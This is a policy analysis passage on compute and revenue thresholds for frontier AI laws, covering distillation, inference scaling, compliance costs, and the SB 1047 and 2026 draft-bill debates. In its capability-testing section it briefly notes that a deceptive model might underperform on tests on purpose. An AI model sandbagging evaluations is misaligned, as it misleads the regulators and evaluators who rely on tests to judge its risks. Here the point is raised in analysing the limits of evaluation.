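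Distillation offers a quicker route. A small developer that trains on a stronger model's answers may get similar abilities with much less compute. The estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves out distilled models, so the real fall could be faster than sixfold. A recital to the EU AI Act, a passage that guides its interpretation, says training compute should include the compute used to generate synthetic data. That would count the compute used to produce the stronger model's answers, but the recital does not mention the usually much larger amount used to train that model.

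Counting the compute used for fine-tuning helps even less, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run, including fine-tuning, can raise performance as much as a five- to 20-fold increase in compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^26, but its official total would barely change. Heim and Koessler recommend leaving these later stages out of the count and lowering the threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten, to allow for them.

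Finally, a user can run the model with more compute, letting it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best. None of this compute counts as training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how a model below the threshold might match models above it this way. The approach has limits, since a model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more compute. Including this compute in the legal total would be awkward, because the same model would then be above or below the threshold depending on who was using it.

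In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected such improvements to come gradually, without letting a model skip several generations. Since then, developers have trained "reasoning models" specifically to think at length. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their late-2025 analysis was a reasoning model, and that frontier progress had roughly doubled in speed from about April 2024. These developments make training compute a less complete guide to ability than it was when lawmakers chose these figures. They don't prove that a small model can overtake a large one, since the leading companies use the same techniques on their largest models.

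### A fixed threshold also catches more models

Some capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold, and ordinary models eventually exceed it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a company that always trains with a tenth of the leader's compute passes any fixed threshold about 17 months after the leader does, and by then its model may be unremarkable.

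The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has grown quickly. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported above that level, several more that outsiders estimated to be above it, and none reported above 10^26. By April 2025, estimates put about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26.

A forecast published that month projected the industry's future training compute and divided it among models of different sizes, following past patterns. Its median for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148), with each year adding more models than the year before. The forecast cited growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year, so Epoch AI's latest figure gives no reason to expect fewer.

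A threshold could also move with the largest training run so far, covering every model within a factor of ten of it. By one estimate, that would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker similarly proposes examining the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a rule, and companies well behind the leaders could be fairly sure of staying exempt.

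A moving threshold stops covering models once others overtake them, even if they are as dangerous as ever. Suppose the largest run today uses 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 10^26. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold will be 2.5 × 10^27 in two years, and a startup that then trains a model with 10^26 FLOP will be exempt. But if training methods have become six times as efficient each year, that model will be as capable as one that would take 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP today, more than today's largest run. A relative threshold makes sense if the main worry is new and unfamiliar abilities, but it does little about older abilities that are still dangerous.

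Lowering the threshold to keep pace with better algorithms, as Altman suggested, would soon bring many startups and university laboratories under the rules. To keep covering models of the same ability after three years at the sixfold annual rate, lawmakers would have to cut a threshold of 10^26 operations to about 4.6 × 10^23. That is less than Meta used to train Llama 3 8B, and such a run costs about $300,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices.

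Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers need less compute to reach the same ability, and also a reason to raise it, because more small developers can afford to cross it. They add that the danger of a given ability can change. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, or society gets better at coping, regulators could safely leave the threshold alone or raise it. The FRONTIER Act would rule out lowering the threshold.

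### Would a capability threshold do better?

Altman's preferred threshold avoids this arithmetic because it would cover a dangerous model however little compute it took to train. But it is hard to find out which models are dangerous.

Before training, a developer can only forecast a model's abilities, and Heim and Koessler report that forecasters disagree widely. Duties that must begin early, such as protecting the model from theft during training, therefore need a trigger other than the model's abilities.

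Tests after training can show that a model has an ability far more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Small changes in the wording of a question can produce very different answers, so a model may fail only because the testers worded the question badly. A company can choose tests that its model is likely to fail, or train it to do poorly on them, and a deceptive model might underperform on purpose. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler want testers to apply fine-tuning and other enhancements before concluding that a model is harmless. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can make the same improvements later.

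*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises setting thresholds with enough safety margin to allow for the uncertainty in risk estimates. For a capability threshold, that could mean adding safeguards when a model can do some of the steps towards making a weapon, before it can do them all. But a wider margin covers more models, including harmless ones that are good at biology.

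Small developers would also need tests to show that they are exempt. The in-depth testing that Heim and Koessler describe often requires subject specialists, which is a serious expense for a university group that wants to publish a small model. If the law lets developers skip the tests when they believe their models are weak, the exemption depends on their own judgement. If a government agency does the testing, it needs staff and some way to choose which of a very large number of models to test.

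Heim and Koessler want to use compute to select which models to test, because it is an easy way to do so, and then use the test results to decide what else the developer must do. Developers below the compute threshold would have no obligations, while those above it would test their models for specific abilities. They also suggest combining compute with the number of users, to catch widely used models that are not especially large. The EU comes closest to this arrangement, but the Commission's power to add models below 10^25 FLOP depends on how much it knows about models that developers have not had to report.

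Researchers do not agree that this combination is enough. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some favour compute thresholds, some oppose them, and others accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. The alternatives it lists include thresholds based on the organisation instead of the model.

A threshold based on a developer's total spending on AI, like the second test in the FRONTIER Act, covers a company that spends heavily even when it releases a small model. Distilling or fine-tuning may keep that model's training compute low, but the company's spending on staff, failed experiments and other models still counts. Regulators also don't have to decide which operations count as training. The developers that spend the most are also likely to be the first to build models with new abilities.

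Other developers will also reach these capabilities. At the sixfold rate, a capability that cost $70 million in compute would cost about $2 million two years later, even without cheaper chips. A newcomer could spend that and stay far below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold.

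## Does a threshold protect small developers or the leading companies?

Altman told senators in 2023 that new rules should weigh on the leading companies, and Marcus warned at the same hearing that they might shut out the small ones. Critics of later bills have often repeated Marcus's warning, and they tend to run together three claims:

- Licensing stops new competitors from reaching the frontier.
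- A threshold set too low catches startups.
- The leading companies back such rules for their own gain.

The claim about gain concerns motive, and proving it would not prove the other two claims. A company can ask for a sensible rule out of self-interest, and a rule it asks for in good faith can still be harmful.

### The critics of 2023

Alex Ratner, who runs the company Snorkel AI and teaches at the University of Washington, agreed with Altman that the risks were serious. But he called the case for licensing "self-serving, designed to reserve AI for a chosen few like OpenAI", according to AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023). He said training was already so expensive that a few technology giants dominated it, and he thought regulation at such an early stage would lock in their lead.

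Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, objected on free-speech grounds, calling a licence to write code "as abhorrent as the government deciding who is allowed to write words". His objection does not depend on what licences cost or whom they favour. Florian Douetteau, head of the software company Dataiku, told the same outlet that licensing was the right track, provided the process could keep pace with the technology.

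The best-known version of the argument about motive comes from the investor Marc Andreessen's June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared the politics of AI to Prohibition, which had both sincere supporters (the Baptists) and supporters who profited from it (the bootleggers). He argued that AI executives who asked for licences were the bootleggers, because a licence would shelter them from competition from startups and open source. Andreessen's firm invests in startups, so he also had a financial stake.

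### What a licence would do to a challenger

If a startup needs official permission before it trains a model above the threshold, it has to raise the money first, from investors who accept that an agency might refuse or take a year to decide. OpenAI or Google can rely on revenue from existing products while it waits. The agency will probably also base its idea of a responsible developer on the companies it already licenses.

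Exempting smaller models doesn't solve this, because a startup needs the licence once it tries to compete with the leading companies. Altman's assurances addressed the worry about hobbyists and small projects but did little for a company that wanted to rival OpenAI.

Public criteria and a fixed deadline for decisions would lower the barrier created by licensing. A newcomer to the frontier also already has to raise a very large sum for computing. The argument is much weaker against the laws passed since 2023, which do not require a licence.

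### What the duties cost

The argument about cost applies to reporting rules as well. Some duties cost roughly the same whatever the size of the company, since somebody has to write the framework, run the tests and deal with the regulator. As an invented example, suppose compliance costs every developer $2 million a year:

| Yearly revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue | Laws and bills with a revenue threshold at this level |
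|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | None of those described above |
| $50 million | 4% | FRONTIER Act, large developers (who must also have spent $1 billion on AI) |
| $500 million | 0.4% | California, New York and Illinois, full duties |
| $5 billion | 0.04% | FRONTIER Act, very large developers (who must also have spent $10 billion) |

Most published estimates of compliance costs concern other kinds of AI rule. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated costs for makers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, under the draft AI Act. Setting up a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The upper figure is 3.3% of annual revenue for a firm that brings in €10 million a year. These forecasts did not cover tests for biological weapons risks or outside evaluation of a frontier model, which could cost much more. The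 leading companies also have a head start on compliance. OpenAI already had a safety board and a set of pre-release tests in 2023, so a law requiring them would add less to its costs than to a newcomer's.

Defenders reply that an exempt startup pays nothing, and that a company able to fund a frontier training run can afford the paperwork. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told WIRED that with the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". The magazine answered that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital, so a handful of promising startups arguably could. But in the invented example, a startup with that much revenue would spend 0.4% of it on compliance. Its investors may resent the cost, but it is a new competitor rather than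 a small developer in the sense Altman and the senators meant.

The argument that anyone who can pay for the training run can pay for compliance is stronger at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^25. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the hypothetical $2 million compliance cost adds roughly 3% to the cost of a $70 million run at 10^26 FLOP, but 29% to that of a $7 million run at 10^25. A law with the lower threshold therefore needs a financial test to spare startups, and the EU AI Act has none. Epoch AI estimated that the French company Mistral used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train its Mistral Large 2 model in 2024. That would put a company far smaller than Google in the same tier, unless it rebuts the presumption.

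### How a law can affect exempt developers

A startup may grow past the threshold, but if the threshold is $500 million in revenue, the added duties are small relative to the company. The change can be more sudden if the startup is sold. California counts the revenue of affiliates, so a small laboratory that has crossed the compute threshold could take on the full duties once a large company buys it.

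Modifying someone else's model can also create legal duties. The policy writer Dean W. Ball has drafted a template statute that counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result. On its own, that definition would include a student who adapts a model over a weekend, so any law that used it would have to protect small developers through its other thresholds.

The largest indirect effect may come through open weights. Two American startups, Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, took the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Neither had to pay for the original training run. If a law made it too risky for a covered developer to publish weights, companies like these would lose a free starting point even though the law placed no duty on them. They could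 keep versions they had already downloaded or turn to developers abroad.

A law is more likely to make developers stop publishing their models if it holds them responsible for what others do with those models. The state laws in force or about to take effect mostly require reports and a published framework, which gives developers little reason to stop. Developers may also stop for reasons of their own. In July 2025, ten months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

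Security rules could also hold back small developers. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would have large developers watch for unauthorised distillation of their models and create channels for reporting it to the government and to one another. Companies have a fair claim to stop customers from copying their models in breach of contract. But distillation is one of the cheapest ways for a small developer to catch up, and a detection system shared among the leading companies would make it harder.

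### The campaign over SB 1047

All of these arguments came up in the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced that February. The bill's first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any later model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was among the loudest opponents. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary and could shift, so startups would end up with burdens meant for large companies. This was a reasonable reading of the first version. As training methods improved, cheaper models would have matched the 2024 standard, and the law would have come to cover small developers. Wiener then added the condition that training must cost more than $100 million. He replied to critics that a startup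 that couldn't spend that much on a single model had nothing to comply with. No agency could have lowered the cost test, so the threshold could no longer shift in the most worrying way.

Meta's main objection was that developers cannot control what others do with a model once they publish its weights, and that holding them responsible for later misuse would discourage them from publishing at all. It argued that this would hurt startups and small businesses that relied on free models.

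Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for the image collection ImageNet, made a similar case in *Fortune* in August 2024. She wrote that the bill would punish original developers for other people's misuse and hold back university research. She also feared that its shutdown requirement would make programmers hesitate to build on a model that somebody might later switch off. Li had recently co-founded World Labs, a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

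Wiener had already amended the bill's shutdown requirement so that a developer had to be able to turn off only the copies it controlled. Nobody would have had to disable a model on a startup's own machines. Li's objection still held for a startup that reached a covered model through the developer's servers, since a shutdown would cut off its service. As for research, supporters pointed out that no university was spending $100 million on a training run. Universities could have lost out only indirectly, if companies had published fewer models.

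The argument over fine-tuning was harder to settle. In August Wiener added the $10 million cost test for fine-tuning. The test protected small companies that modify a model, but it left more of the risk with the large company that publishes it, which was Meta's complaint. That gave the large company a reason not to publish. Supporters answered that the bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that nobody would ever misuse a model. That standard lowers the publisher's risk, but it leaves a court to decide what reasonable care means once the weights are public.

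The companies' positions on the bill are also evidence about their motives. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made some of them, told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it. If the bill would have protected leading companies from competition, three of them either didn't realise this or cared more about avoiding the duties. Their opposition is evidence against treating every frontier rule as an attempt by leading companies to shut out competitors, but it is little help in judging the licences proposed in 2023, which would have worked differently.

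After the veto, Li helped lead an expert group that Newsom convened to advise on AI rules. Anthropic (2025) cited the group's work when it endorsed SB 53, and said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, the provision that had most worried publishers of open weights.

### The draft bill of October 2026

The dispute resumed in October 2026 over a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to some congressional offices. The draft grew out of the company's June framework, in which the duties apply only to developers that meet two conditions. They must build models with more than 10^25 FLOP, and they must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous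 AI deployments* noted that this combination captures only a small number. The companies it does capture would have to:

- publish a safety framework, and a risk report every six months;
- report serious incidents within 15 days;
- hire an independent evaluator;
- protect their models against theft, and test those protections.

A startup with $20 million in revenue that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent less than $1 billion a year on research would have no duties under the June framework. The draft bill has two tiers, according to Rijo (2026) in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, and would count this startup as a frontier developer, as it would anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, whatever their income. The $500 million revenue test separates the larger companies from the rest. Rijo says the main duties fall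 on the biggest laboratories, which would publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside experts to assess their models every 180 days.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the compute threshold on 17 October. He wrote on X that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation, Sacks said the threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise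 Costs*, which reported these remarks, gives no figure for the costs.

Sacks is right about the distance from the leaders. If the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year, a company that uses a hundredth as much is a little under three years behind them. Many startups can raise enough money for a training run that reaches the threshold. The threshold would therefore cover companies that nobody would call frontier developers today, and it would cover more of them each year. But because training methods are improving quickly, being behind the leaders doesn't show that these companies' models are harmless.

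Whether this would hurt startups depends on what lower-tier developers would have to do. Duties as light as California's for smaller developers might cost $50,000 a year (another invented figure), or 0.5% of revenue for a company with $10 million in annual revenue. If lower-tier developers had to hire evaluators twice a year, Sacks's complaint would be serious.

The compute figure alone also doesn't support the phrase "most of Silicon Valley", since most startups don't train large models from scratch. But the draft counts later fine-tuning together with the original training run, so a startup that lightly adapts a large open-weight model could face the same uncertainty as under the Illinois law. Congress could address most of Sacks's objection without moving the threshold by applying duties only to developers that meet both the compute test and a financial test, as the June framework does.

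Sacks had also made the claim about motive in July, when he said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", but he was talking about attempts to label Chinese open-weight models as stolen property, not about a compute threshold. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, noted that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model. It also did not sign an industry letter defending such models, which OpenAI and Google signed after some delay. Cheap open models compete with Anthropic's products, so the company has an interest in the outcome. It would also be subject to the heaviest duties in its own draft.

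### The safety advocates' complaint

Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak, mainly because it would make a dangerous model hard to stop. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators, and that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Such audits would reduce the cost that worries Sacks, but they would be worth less to the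 public.

Hashim also saw self-interest in the draft, but he thought Anthropic wanted to protect itself from the government, while Sacks thought it wanted rules that would burden its rivals. Both could be partly right, but neither view helps Congress decide where to set the compute threshold.

Anthropic responded mostly to the safety advocates. A spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, promised to revise the language that overrides state laws, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He was also open to changing the burden of proof in court and the "risk thresholds", by which he meant the amount of harm rather than compute.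 The rewrite that Stanciuc reported also concerned state laws and did not change the 10^25 figure.

Amodei's appeal at the end of November met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task in writing it.
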